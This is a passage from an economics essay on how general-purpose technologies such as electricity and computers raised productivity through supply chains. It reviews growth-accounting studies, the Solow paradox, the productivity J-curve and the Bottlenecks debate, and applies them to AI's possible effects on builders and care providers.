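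Most of that saving probably had little to do with electricity. Bakker and colleagues measured spillovers by comparing 19 manufacturing industries, as David had done with a smaller sample. In the 1920s, each extra percentage point of growth in an industry's electric motor capacity per hour of work went with about 0.2 points more acceleration in TFP. From this they attribute 0.60 of the 4.73 points of annual TFP growth in manufacturing, or about an eighth, to electricity spillovers. If the same share applied to the materials makers, electricity spillovers would have saved builders around 0.1 percent a year.

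Bakker and colleagues ran a similar test on electrical and transport equipment for 1929 to 1941 and found a weak link within manufacturing and none across 37 industries that included mining and construction. All of these tests measure whether an industry gained from its own equipment. They don't measure the gain from buying cheaper goods from an electrified supplier, and value-added accounts leave out purchased inputs.

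Customers' measured TFP may include some of that gain anyway. For the 1930s, Bakker and colleagues generally divided each industry's value added in dollars by the price of its products. If materials became cheaper while the product's price stayed the same, value added rose, and so did measured output, even if the industry was working just as before.

Farm TFP fell until 1919, then grew 1.1 percent a year in the 1920s and 2.5 percent a year in the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues credit this growth partly to new products, including artificial fertiliser, which took large amounts of electricity to make. A farm with no electric motor could thus benefit from cheap power through the products it bought, but only after chemists had invented them.

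Electrification also moved workers between industries. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* compares US counties between 1910 and 1940, using their potential for hydroelectric power to isolate the effect of new high-voltage lines. The average expansion of the lines raised the share of machine operators and similar workers by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1 points.

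### The general-purpose technology model and its critics

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard model of a general-purpose technology in 1995. In their model, one industry improves the technology, and many others invent ways to apply it. Improvements on each side make the other side's improvements more valuable, but each side pays for its own and receives only part of the joint gain.

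Suppose a utility could bring reliable power to a factory for $60,000, and the owner could redesign the factory to use it for $90,000. Together the changes would bring in $160,000, which is $10,000 more than they cost, but neither is worth anything alone. If the price of power splits the $160,000 evenly, the owner gets $80,000 and refuses, so the utility doesn't build the line. Neighbouring factories that could have used the same line lose too. The model therefore predicts that there is too little innovation and that it comes too late. Detroit Edison's free engineering would be one way round the problem, because the utility took on part of the customer's cost.

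Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, emphasise a different cause of delay. In their account, an industry's progress depends on all its suppliers improving together, so it has to wait for the slowest important supplier to catch up. The machine-tool makers of 1904 fit this description, since a factory couldn't use unit drive well until somebody sold machines designed for it.

Redesign can also distort measured productivity. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, describes this effect, known as the *productivity J-curve*. When a business pays staff to reorganise, its accounts record the cost but do not count the new organisation as output. Measured productivity is too low while businesses reorganise and too high afterwards. If American factories spent the 1910s reorganising, part of the jump in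 manufacturing TFP growth from 0.0 to 4.7 percent came from this mismeasurement.

Syverson estimates that past booms linked to general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Bakker and colleagues attribute much less to electricity, about 0.23 points a year in the 1920s, or 14 percent of the economy's TFP growth. That figure combines TFP growth in electric utilities and electrical machinery makers with spillovers in manufacturing. Syverson's estimate is larger mainly because it counts the whole acceleration, while theirs counts only the part they can tie to electricity.

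They also dispute the economist Robert Gordon's broader claim that the rapid growth of the mid-twentieth century came from four groups of great inventions: electricity, the combustion engine, chemicals, and entertainment and communications. The industries in these groups produced 38 percent of TFP growth from 1899 to 1941. The share falls to 21 percent without wholesale and retail trade, which Gordon includes because of supermarkets and lorries. With trade included, adding spillovers raises the share to between 50 and 56 percent for 1919 to 1941.

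Crafts rejects another popular use of the concept, which explains a slowdown in late nineteenth-century Britain as the gap between steam and electricity. Steam engines' contribution to growth in industrial output per worker through capital deepening was still rising, from 0.04 percentage points a year in 1800–30 to 0.11 in 1830–70 and 0.20 in 1870–1910.

Defenders of the concept of a general-purpose technology reply that only the early theories predicted a slowdown in productivity growth followed by a surge, and that a technology can be general-purpose without causing either. This answers the critics, but if general-purpose technologies can accompany any pattern of productivity growth, calling AI one does little to help predict when or where gains will appear.

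### How far a few cases go

The electric motor is good evidence that a user can gain far more from an input than the input's share of costs suggests. One well-documented case shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Economists classify steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies because both eventually transformed industry, and they leave out promising technologies that never spread beyond one part of the economy. Steam and electricity are therefore poor evidence of how often promising technologies spread.

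Steam and electricity are also a poor guide to timing. Steam had its largest effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and a technology that needs no new boilers or buildings could spread faster.

Several other things changed along with the motors in the 1920s. High-school enrolment among Americans aged 14 to 17 rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938, lorries and cars spread, and industry was recovering from the disruption of the First World War. A regression on 19 industries can't do much to separate these causes. Differences in motor use explain about a fifth of the variation in how much the industries accelerated.

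European factories provide a partial check, because by the 1930s manufacturers in Britain, Germany and the United States used similar techniques in many modern industries. Yet manufacturing output per hour fell relative to the American level in both European countries, from 60 percent in 1909 to 45 percent in 1936 in Germany, and from 50 percent in 1899 to 37 percent in 1938 in Britain. Bakker and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how efficiently firms used their equipment. They point to America's better-educated workers, stronger competition and firms that were more willing to scrap old machines.

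## Historical evidence: computers and the industries that used them

Computers are better documented than steam or electricity, because BEA and BLS were already publishing detailed figures for each industry while businesses were buying them. Still, economists took more than a decade to find computers' effect on productivity in those figures. In July 1987 Robert Solow, who had developed the standard way of calculating TFP, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The puzzle became known as the *Solow paradox*.

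### How economists settled the Solow paradox

Ten years later little had changed. In February 1997 BLS estimated that output per hour in US business outside farming had grown 1.0 percent a year from 1991 to 1996, compared with 2.8 percent from 1947 to 1973. The Congressional Budget Office expected growth of 1.2 percent a year over the next decade. By January 2001 it expected 2.7 percent.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, trace this change of mind. One reason was that businesses owned few computers when Solow wrote. Oliner and Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers made up less than 1 percent of all inputs by value between 1980 and 1992. Computers contributed 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27 percent annual growth in output, and an input that small can't add much more, however fast it improves. Between 1995 and 2000, real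 investment in information technology (IT), meaning computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, grew by 22 percent a year. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel credited the making and use of IT with three quarters of the growth in output per hour from 1996 to 2001.

Better statistics also helped economists reach a consensus that IT mattered for growth, which Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, place about 13 years after Solow's remark. In 1996 BEA adopted output measures that account for buyers switching to products that are getting cheaper, and in 1999 it reclassified software as investment. In the same period, BLS made more use of price indexes that adjust for improvements in computers.

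BLS first estimated that output per hour grew by 0.8 percent in 1996. It revised the figure to 1.9 percent a year later and to 2.7 percent by 2007. An economist who looked for the computer boom in early 1997 would have missed it, although it had already begun.

### Making computers, buying them and reorganising around them

Jorgenson and colleagues use the same kind of growth accounting that Crafts applied to steam. They separate TFP growth among IT makers, growth in IT per hour worked, and TFP growth outside IT production, which would include any gains from reorganising.

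TFP growth in IT production can be estimated from the fall in IT prices by running the earlier price equation in reverse. This method gives growth of 10.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2005. IT was about 4.6 percent of output, so IT producers contributed 0.49 percentage points a year to growth in the private economy.

| Percentage points a year | 1959–73 | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
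| TFP growth in making IT | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| More IT per hour worked | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| TFP growth in everything else | 1.05 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| More of other capital per hour worked | 1.19 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Better-qualified workers | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Growth of output per hour | 2.82 | 1.49 | 2.70 | 3.09 |

*Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding. They cover the US private economy, including the services of housing and of durable goods that households own.*

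Output per hour grew 1.22 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2000 than in 1973–95. Half of that increase (0.61 points) came from businesses buying more IT. The remainder came from faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP), with IT producers contributing 0.34 points and the rest of the economy 0.28 points.

The second row of the table comes closest to a supply-chain effect. Computers are investment goods, like cranes, so cheaper computers raise value added per hour in the industries that use them but not those industries' TFP. Standard theory therefore predicted gains in the first two rows and none in the third, unless other factors were at work.

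After 2000, IT prices fell by 4.8 percent a year, compared with 8.6 percent in the late 1990s, and growth in real IT investment dropped to 1.7 percent a year. Output per hour still grew faster than before. Making and buying IT explained only 24 percent of the increase in growth relative to 1973–95, while TFP growth outside IT production explained 39 percent. Much of the rest came from other capital per hour, which rose mainly because people were working fewer hours.

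The question was whether computers had caused the TFP growth outside IT production. Robert Gordon was the most persistent doubter. In 2000 he attributed part of the boom to the business cycle and found no spillover to industries outside computing. He later argued that some of the boom's causes were one-time events, such as the invention of the internet and the rush to replace old systems before 2000. Data for the whole economy can't settle the question, because TFP growth outside IT production is calculated as a remainder and includes the effects of every other cause.

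### Heavy users and light users

*Investing in Information Technology* (Stiroh, 2001) tests for an effect on users by comparing industries that had a lot of IT with industries that had little. It uses BEA data on output per worker and compares growth in 1987–95 with growth in 1995–99. It sets apart the two industries that made IT equipment and splits the others at the median by IT's share of their capital stock in 1995. Using the 1995 share reduces the risk of mistaking cause for effect, since an industry that is already growing fast can afford more computers.

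| Growth in output per worker, percent a year | 1987–95 | 1995–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 industries that made IT | 8.5 | 12.2 | +3.7 |
| 26 industries with much IT | 1.2 | 3.2 | +2.0 |
| 29 industries with little IT | 1.9 | 2.3 | +0.4 |

With industries weighted by employment, the heavy users of computers gained 1.4 points and the light users only 0.1. The business cycle alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the boom would have had to favour exactly the industries that had bought computers.

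The test is weak evidence on users' TFP because output per worker also rises when workers get more equipment or use more purchased inputs. Stiroh's heavy users could therefore have gained simply by buying computers. Highfill and Samuels note that when Stiroh tested TFP directly in a 2002 study, he found no link with IT investment. Some of the largest gains in output per worker are also doubtful, since the very fast growth in two finance industries may reflect how BEA measured their output.

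Basu and Fernald, in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology* (2008), calculated TFP for 40 industries from 1987 to 2004. The table shows TFP, measured against value added, for some of their broader industry groups.

| TFP growth, percent a year | 1987–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–04 | IT's share of value added in 2004, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that made IT, including machinery | 6.8 | 14.9 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
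| Wholesale trade | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Retail trade | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Mining | 3.5 | −0.4 | −3.1 | 2.6 |
| Construction | 0.0 | −2.9 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Other services, including health and social care | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| All private business outside farming | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

*The last column is the income that Basu and Fernald attribute to IT capital, as a share of value added.*

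Wholesale and retail trade together produced about 16 percent of value added. Multiplying each one's acceleration after 1995 by its share gives 0.36 points, slightly more than the 0.34 points from the industries that made IT. These contributions add up to more than the whole economy's acceleration of 0.47 points, so the remaining industries slowed on balance.

### Why shops and warehouses gained

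Much of a shop's work is working out what has sold, what is on the shelf and what to order next. Once tills record each sale electronically, a chain can restock based on actual sales, keep less stock in the back room and send lorries straight to the stores that need them. These changes require new warehouses, new routines and new agreements with suppliers. Basu and Fernald give Wal-Mart's stock-control system as an example, and point out that rivals could copy such ideas for a fraction of the development cost.

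The equipment was a small part of this. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, counted wholesale and retail trade among the industries that had invested heavily in IT. Wholesalers ranked very high on his measure, with IT making up 20.7 percent of their capital stock in 1999. But trade uses fairly little capital, and by 2004 income from IT capital was only 1.9 percent of retailers' value added. If retailers' IT stock had grown by 20 percent a year, it would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to their output growth. Their TFP, which excludes that contribution, grew by 4.5 percent a year.

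Computers probably don't account for all of the 4.5 percent. Jorgenson and colleagues list stronger competition among the possible causes of TFP growth in industries that used IT, and retailing was also moving to larger stores. But computers affected the central task of retailers, whereas builders used them mostly for drawings, bids and wages and laid bricks as before.

### What mining, construction and care recorded

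Income from IT made up only 0.2 percent of construction's value added in 1990, compared with 4.9 percent across private business. By 2004 the share had risen to 2.4 percent, but construction's total factor productivity was falling. Stiroh found that output per worker grew faster after 1995 in eight of ten broad sectors, including construction, but he used older data and did not subtract the growth of other inputs.

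Mining was one of the two sectors that slowed in Stiroh's comparison, and its TFP also fell in Basu and Fernald's. Care is counted in a large group with schools, hotels and restaurants, so its own results can't be seen. IT's share of that group's value added was an above-average 5.9 percent in 2004, yet the group's TFP barely grew, so owning many computers didn't guarantee TFP growth.

The longer record in the joint BEA and BLS industry account shows a similar pattern. According to BEA (2026), the US economy grew by 2.33 percent a year from 1997 to 2024, and TFP growth contributed 0.65 percentage points of that. The table shows how much some of the 63 industries contributed to aggregate TFP growth, calculated as each industry's TFP growth multiplied by its Domar weight.

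| Contribution to US TFP growth, 1997–2024 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Computer and electronic products | 0.169 |
| Retail trade | 0.101 |
| Computer systems design | 0.073 |
| Publishing, including software | 0.048 |
| Wholesale trade | 0.002 |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 0.053 |
| Hospitals and nursing and residential care | −0.001 |
| Social assistance | −0.001 |
| Construction | −0.057 |
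| All industries | 0.65 |

Computer and electronic products accounted for over a quarter of all TFP growth while producing about 1.5 percent of value added. Systems design, software publishing and data processing contributed another 0.025 points, bringing the combined share to nearly half. Businesses' use of IT equipment and software as capital added a further 0.42 points a year to GDP growth.

Construction subtracted about 1.5 percent from the level of GDP over the 27 years, for reasons that economists still dispute. Care had almost no effect, although the figure for nursing homes includes hospitals. Mining did well, but nearly all its gain came from oil and gas extraction. Mining's TFP was falling until 2004 in Basu and Fernald's data, so the improvement probably came later, when new drilling methods opened up shale deposits. Those methods used computers, but an industry total can't separate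 the effect of the computers from that of the drilling itself.

### The productivity J-curve

Even the industries that gained from computers did so years after adopting them. The main explanation for the delay is the productivity J-curve, in which official figures understate productivity while businesses reorganise and overstate it later. Suppose a wholesaler with value added of $100 million a year spends three years rebuilding its warehouses around a computer system, using staff whose normal work was worth $2 million a year. The wage bill stays the same while measured output drops, so measured TFP falls by 2 percent and stays low until the staff return to their normal work. If the new warehouses then bring in an extra $1 million a year, measured TFP ends up 1 percent above where it started.

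The wholesaler invested $6 million in improving its organisation and is earning a return on it, but on paper it had three bad years followed by a gain that cost nothing.

Basu and Fernald turned this idea into a test. Nobody records how much businesses spend on reorganising, but a firm that buys a lot of IT is probably reorganising too. Industries that invested heavily in the past should therefore have faster TFP growth now, and industries that are investing heavily now should have slower growth. For each industry they multiplied the growth of its IT capital by IT's share of its output, and then estimated

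change in TFP growth = constant + 7.15 × (IT growth × share, 1987–2000) − 5.12 × (IT growth × share, 2000–04)

where the change runs from the 1990s to 2000–04. Take an industry where IT earned 2 percent of revenue and the stock of IT grew by 10 percent a year throughout, so that each term in brackets is 0.2. Its past investment would go with an extra 1.4 points of TFP growth and its current investment with 1.0 point less, for a net gain of 0.4 points over an industry with no IT. Anyone who looked only at current investment would conclude that computers did harm.

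The pattern fits the theory, with lags of roughly 5 to 15 years. *ICT as a General Purpose Technology*, a later study of US data, also finds a positive effect that arrived only after a period of learning. But Basu and Fernald had only 37 industries, and their estimate for current investment is less than twice its standard error, so the true effect could be zero. They also chose the time periods without much guidance from theory, and they call their results preliminary. Good management could also explain both why an industry bought IT in the 1990s and why it grew faster afterwards.

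Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, used share prices to measure the hidden investment. If $1 million of computers goes with an extra $3 million in a company's market value, they treat the $2 million difference as the value of the training and reorganisation that came with the computers. When they add such investments back, mostly those linked to software, US TFP at the end of 2017 is 15.9 percent above the official level. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004.

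Between those dates the gap widened by about 0.3 points a year. On this estimate, official figures were still understating productivity growth thirty years after Solow's remark, and the economy as a whole had not yet reached the stage at which they overstate it. The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. A company that can charge high prices because it has few rivals also has a high market value, so part of the estimated reorganisation could reflect market power. The method also works only for companies with a share price, which excludes most builders and nursing homes.

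*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) describes research that found a similar dip and recovery among manufacturers using industrial AI. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming that gains will always follow poor early results. Researchers can use the J-curve to explain almost any disappointing result because, as Basu and Fernald admit, they can assume nearly any amount of hidden investment when they have no measure of it.

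### Did the gains end?

In 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues expected output per hour to grow by about 2.5 percent a year over the next decade. Their pessimistic case, 1.4 percent, turned out to be closer. Syverson's slides *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022) show that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. Wang and Pearson, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that both the acceleration and the later slowdown in US total factor productivity (TFP) were widespread across industries, and concluded that TFP had probably returned to its slower long-run trend.

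Retailing's productivity gains may have stopped after 2004. Its TFP grew 4.5 percent a year from 1997 to 2004, and with 8.7 percent of value added, it contributed 0.39 points a year to aggregate TFP growth, or 2.7 points over the seven years. In the BEA account, it contributed 0.101 points a year over 27 years, which also comes to 2.7 points. If the two sets of figures were comparable, retailers would have gained nothing more in the twenty years after 2004, and wholesalers would have lost what they had gained. But the sets differ in several ways, including later revisions and BEA's adjustment for workers' education, so some of the early gain may never have existed.

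A one-time gain would make sense for this technology, because a faster computer makes little further difference once every large chain has rebuilt its warehouses. The J-curve is a more hopeful explanation, in which businesses were still investing in software but official figures missed the investment. But the gap had already reached 11.3 percent by the end of 2004, so official figures also understated growth during the boom. Hidden investment can explain the slowdown only to the extent that the gap widened faster after 2004. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson attribute the slowdown to uneven progress among the users' suppliers.

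Others suspect that the output of services is poorly measured. Basu and Fernald sort industries by how well statisticians can measure their output. The poorly measured ones, including construction, finance and health care, produced 56 percent of value added. If a new records system prevents a resident from getting the wrong medicine, the nursing home's measured output doesn't change. Care may therefore have gained more from computers than its TFP shows.

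Mismeasurement explains the slowdown less well. An error of the same size every year lowers measured growth equally before and after 2004, so the errors would have had to get worse to explain the slowdown. *Productivity Paradox*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, accepts that statistics miss much of the digital economy but finds that this is only a partial explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Syverson's finding that the value of unmeasured digital goods is probably too small to account for the slowdown.

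### Buying and redesigning

Cheaper computers reached construction through its purchases, much as theory predicts, but the effect was small because builders bought few of them. If the stock of IT grew by 20 percent a year, it would have added about 0.04 percentage points to the annual growth of builders' output in 1990 and 0.5 points in 2004. Construction's total factor productivity fell by 2.9 percent a year in the late 1990s and by 1.0 percent a year in the early 2000s, so the gain from computers would have been hard to see in output per hour.

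Redesigning work around computers produced much larger gains, but only in some industries. This fits Foerster and colleagues' finding that the IT boom didn't raise a TFP trend common to all sectors. Cheap computers were not enough, since care and related industries had plenty of them. Among computer users, the businesses that gained most mainly moved goods according to information, and they had to change how they did it.

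One industry's redesign could still lower costs in another that buys from it. Suppose builders spend 35 cents of each dollar on materials, as in the three-industry example, and a fifth of this, or 7 cents, goes to the wholesalers who stock and deliver them. Wholesalers' TFP growth of 4.3 percent a year is about 2.7 percent measured against gross output. If wholesalers passed all of this gain on in lower prices, builders' costs would fall by 0.19 percent a year, about as much as railways saved a Victorian builder on freight.

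AI may show up even less in builders' productivity figures than computers did. Many businesses pay for AI by the month or get it as part of an engineer's or accountant's service, so it reaches them as an intermediate input rather than as investment. A builder could save money through AI for years without any change in its measured TFP or real value added.

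## Statistical tests of spillovers between suppliers and customers

The saving to builders from better-run wholesalers was calculated by assuming that wholesalers passed their gains on. Economists can also look for such effects directly, using data on many industries over many years to estimate how much an industry's output, jobs or TFP changes when something happens to its suppliers or customers.

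The main difficulty is that linked industries often have good and bad years together for reasons other than spillovers. When interest rates fall, households order more houses, and builders and window makers both do well. A convincing test needs a change that starts at one end of the supply chain and can reach the other only through purchases.

### Supply shocks and demand shocks

In theory, productivity gains travel downstream to customers and changes in demand travel upstream to suppliers. In *Networks and the Macroeconomy*, Acemoglu and colleagues tested this with four kinds of shock to US manufacturing industries. Competition from Chinese imports and changes in federal spending affected demand, while TFP growth and foreign patenting, which gives an industry new ideas to use, affected supply.

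For each kind of shock they estimated, in simplified form,

growth this year = *a* × own shock last year + *b* × suppliers' shocks last year + *c* × customers' shocks last year

The suppliers' and customers' terms use the Leontief inverse as weights, so they include indirect links. If the theory holds, *b* should be large and *c* close to zero after a supply shock, and the reverse after a demand shock. The estimates broadly fit this pattern. The total effects through suppliers and customers were also larger than the direct effects on the industries where the shocks began.

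This is good evidence that effects spread in the direction the theory predicts, at least among factories. It doesn't show that customers became more productive, since cheaper inputs can raise their output without changing their TFP. Testing whether suppliers change their customers' productivity requires looking at the customers' own TFP.

### Uneven progress among suppliers

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu and colleagues test their idea that slow suppliers hold an industry back. Their main example is the car. The first successful hybrid, the Toyota Prius of 1997, still relied on a petrol engine because its nickel battery could only assist it. Lithium-ion batteries solved this problem, which better software and sensors could not, and also made possible the drones that now inspect buildings. GPS removed a similar obstacle for mining and oil exploration.

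In their model, each innovation in an industry raises its productivity by a fixed factor, and innovations arrive at the rate

φ = *H*(Σ α*ⱼ* *h*(*Aⱼ*))

where *Aⱼ* is the productivity of supplier *j*, α*ⱼ* is that supplier's share of the industry's inputs, and *h* and *H* are increasing functions. Everything depends on the shape of *h*. If it flattens as *A* rises, further progress by a supplier that is already far ahead helps less than the same progress by one that lags.

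Suppose *h* is the square root and *H* the square. If two equally important suppliers both have a productivity of 100, the rate is 100. If one is at 150 and the other at 50, the average is still 100 but the rate is 93. If *h* curved the other way, the rate would be above 100, so the industry would do better with unequal suppliers. The shape of *h* has to be estimated from the data.

An approximation turns the model into an equation that they can estimate:

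customer's TFP growth = β₁ × average TFP growth of its suppliers + β₂ × variance of its suppliers' TFP growth + period effect + everything else

The variance measures how far the suppliers' growth rates lie from their average. Both terms weight each supplier by its share of the customer's spending on intermediate inputs, taken from the table for the start of the period. If uneven progress is harmful, β₂ is negative.

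They estimated this over five-year periods for 462 narrow manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. A second version adds 42 broader industries outside manufacturing, for which TFP figures begin only in 1987. In the manufacturing baseline, β₁ is 0.810 and β₂ is −0.744, with a standard error of 0.121. The standard error indicates how far chance could have moved an estimate. β₂ is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

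Two invented customers show what these numbers mean. Each buys half its inputs from one supplier and half from another.

| Over five years | Window maker | Lift maker |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth of first supplier | 10% (glass) | 30% (electronics) |
| TFP growth of second supplier | 10% (frames) | −10% (castings) |
| Average | 10% | 10% |
| Variance | 0 | 0.04 |
| Effect of the average on the customer's TFP | +8.1 points | +8.1 points |
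| Effect of the variance | 0 | −3.0 points |
| Total | +8.1 points | +5.1 points |

Each supplier is 20 points from the average, so the lift maker's variance is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.04. Multiplying this by −0.744 gives the 3-point penalty.

### How well the result holds up

The estimate of β₂ stays negative in every version in the table below, but its size and precision vary a good deal.

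| Version | Effect of supplier variance (β₂) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1977–2007 (baseline) | −0.744 | 0.121 |
| The same, allowing each industry its own trend | −0.912 | 0.118 |
| Manufacturing, weighting industries by sales | −0.617 | 0.255 |
| Manufacturing without computers and electronics | −1.231 | 0.587 |
| All 504 industries, 1987–2007 | −0.905 | 0.158 |
| All industries, weighting by sales | −0.303 | 0.280 |
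| All industries, weighting by sales and allowing trends | −0.712 | 0.280 |
| All industries, 1982–2007, using foreign productivity | −0.902 | 0.385 |
| 30 industries in the US and eight European countries | −0.820 | 0.211 |

Computers and electronics pulled so far ahead of other industries that they account for much of the rise in variance. The effect remains when they are excluded, but its standard error is almost five times as large.

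Using foreign productivity addresses the problem that suppliers and their customers may share good and bad years. Acemoglu and colleagues predicted US suppliers' productivity from that of the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and used only the predicted part. This would remove the effect of a local event that hit an American supplier and its customer together. The result is close to the ordinary estimate. However, the European figures cover only 29 broad industries and predict American productivity rather weakly, and a version that uses industries' ranks gives estimates from −0.667 to −1.480.

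They also found that uneven progress among an industry's suppliers over the next five years does not go with slow TFP growth now. Such a link would have been a sign that something else was behind both. Uneven progress among an industry's customers does go with slow TFP growth, and in manufacturing its association with TFP growth remains clearly negative (−0.529, with a standard error of 0.151) after they control for suppliers and industry trends. The model contains no such effect, so some other force common to linked industries may explain it.

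Bad price data could also create a false result, because TFP depends on price indexes. Adding suppliers' prices to the equation barely changes β₂. Patents provide a second check that doesn't use prices. For this check, Acemoglu and colleagues treated technical fields as industries and the fields their patents cite as suppliers. Fields gained fewer patents when the fields they cited advanced unevenly (estimate −0.959, standard error 0.266). When they left out the class of patents that includes computing, the estimate shrank to −0.102, which is effectively zero. They found a similar pattern among individual firms, except in one version of the test, where the sign reversed.

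### The missing productivity growth

The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries rose from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to about 0.006 later. If uneven progress slows growth, this rise could help explain why manufacturing did badly despite the boom in electronics. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that manufacturing TFP, which grew by 3.3 percent in 1997–2007, would have grown by 6.5 percent if the variance of TFP growth among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level. That is close to the rates of the previous two decades.

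These numbers are more fragile than the regression. In their April 2023 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that manufacturing TFP fell by 1.6 percent in 1997–2007 and would have grown by 3.1 percent if the variance had not risen. They weighted industries by real value added in the draft and by sales in the published version. They also calculated how much manufacturing TFP growth would rise if the ten fastest industries grew slightly slower and the slower half grew just enough faster to keep average growth the same. The increase was 1.1 percentage points in the draft and is 0.6 in the published version.

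The size of the gap is also surprising. The sales-weighted estimate behind the calculation is −0.624, so a rise in variance of 0.004 would produce a loss of a quarter of a percentage point. A loss of 3.2 points would require a rise of about 0.05. That is possible if the variance rose enormously for a few industries with very large sales, which would again mean mostly electronics. The calculation would then describe those industries better than it describes manufacturing in general.

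Acemoglu and colleagues call the magnitudes suggestive but not definitive. They also do not recommend that governments try to even out progress across industries. Some industries may lag because their problems are harder, and moving research money to them would then slow progress elsewhere.

### The critics

John Fernald discussed *Bottlenecks* at the conference where it was presented, and Fernald and Piga (2023) later set out objections in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*. Their first objection is that the manufacturing database in *Bottlenecks* looks very different from other sources, so the paper says little about the slowdowns of the 1970s and mid-2000s or the boom between them. The period in which *Bottlenecks* finds missing growth, 1997 to 2007, also includes most of the computer boom.

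The second objection is that the same database has odd figures for how costs divide between labour, capital and materials. Correcting them made the result slightly stronger, if anything. Acemoglu and colleagues adopted a correction that Fernald proposed and found much the same pattern.

The third objection is the most serious. Fernald and Piga repeated the analysis with more reliable but less detailed industry data and found that uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. They conclude that its harm to growth is an intriguing but unproven conjecture.

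*Bottlenecks* still finds its result after merging its American industries into 30 broad groups, and finds it again in separate European data, so a lack of detail doesn't by itself make the result vanish. But merging figures doesn't make them more accurate, and the European regressions are little evidence of whether the American database is sound. Detail could still matter, because broad data can't show a drug maker waiting for better basic chemicals if both are in a single chemicals industry. On this evidence, even the sign of β₂ is uncertain outside one database.

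### Jobs in linked industries

Suppliers' productivity can also change how many people their customers employ. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, David Autor and Anna Salomons (2018) used four decades of industry data from rich countries. They treated total factor productivity (TFP) growth that an industry shares with the same industry in other countries as a sign of automation, and separated its effect on jobs in that industry from its effects in other industries.

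If engineering practices automate their drafting, they need fewer drafters for each set of plans, though lower fees may bring in some extra work. Builders pay less for plans, so they can offer houses at lower prices and may hire more bricklayers. Lower prices also let households spend more on everything else. Autor and Salomons found that automation cut employment in the industry where it occurred, but that employment gains in customer industries and from higher overall demand more than made up for the loss. Labour's share of income fell in the automating industry, and other industries did not make up for the fall.

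This suggests that automation at suppliers could raise employment in construction and care, which is different from raising productivity there. Felipe, Bajaro and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Technical Progress and Employment*, object to the method. By definition, employment growth equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If output grows by 3 percent and output per worker by 2 percent, employment must grow by 1 percent, whatever the causes. A regression of employment on productivity that leaves out output therefore partly reproduces this arithmetic. They argue that TFP has the same problem, because statisticians calculate it as a remainder from the same accounts.

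The objection is strongest for estimates of how an industry's productivity affects its own jobs. It is weaker for estimates of the effect on customer industries, because no accounting identity connects, for example, bricklayers' employment with engineers' TFP. Those estimates still depend on TFP being a fair measure of automation, which Felipe and colleagues deny.

### Floods, earthquakes and single firms

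Natural disasters come closer to an experiment, since a flood at a supplier's factory is unrelated to how well its customers are run. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed American listed companies whose suppliers were in the path of major disasters. They knew who supplied whom because listed companies must disclose customers that account for more than a tenth of their sales.

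When a disaster hit one of a company's suppliers, the company's sales growth dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points. The drop was larger when the company couldn't easily buy the supplier's product elsewhere. The company's other suppliers also lost sales, even though no disaster had hit them. We would expect this if inputs are complements in the short run. For example, a car maker that can't get gearboxes stops buying tyres. The result also fits the evidence from the Japanese earthquake, where the effects spread to suppliers as well as customers.

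Buyers limit the damage by substituting other inputs. In the slides *Network Bottlenecks and Market Power*, Kariel (2025) contrasts the Japanese evidence with research on how buyers switch inputs, and gives the pandemic semiconductor shortage as a case where a few pivotal manufacturers held up the car industry.

Disaster studies provide the most reliable evidence that links between firms matter, but they measure losses, and an equal gain need not have the opposite effect. If an engineer delivers plans two weeks late, a builder's crew may stand idle, but plans that arrive two weeks early don't help a crew that is still waiting for concrete to set on its previous job. The finding on specific inputs is still useful, because structural drawings are made for a particular site, whereas a builder can buy payroll processing from anyone. If AI makes engineers faster and more reliable, builders may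 benefit more from fewer delays than from lower fees.

### Effects over several years

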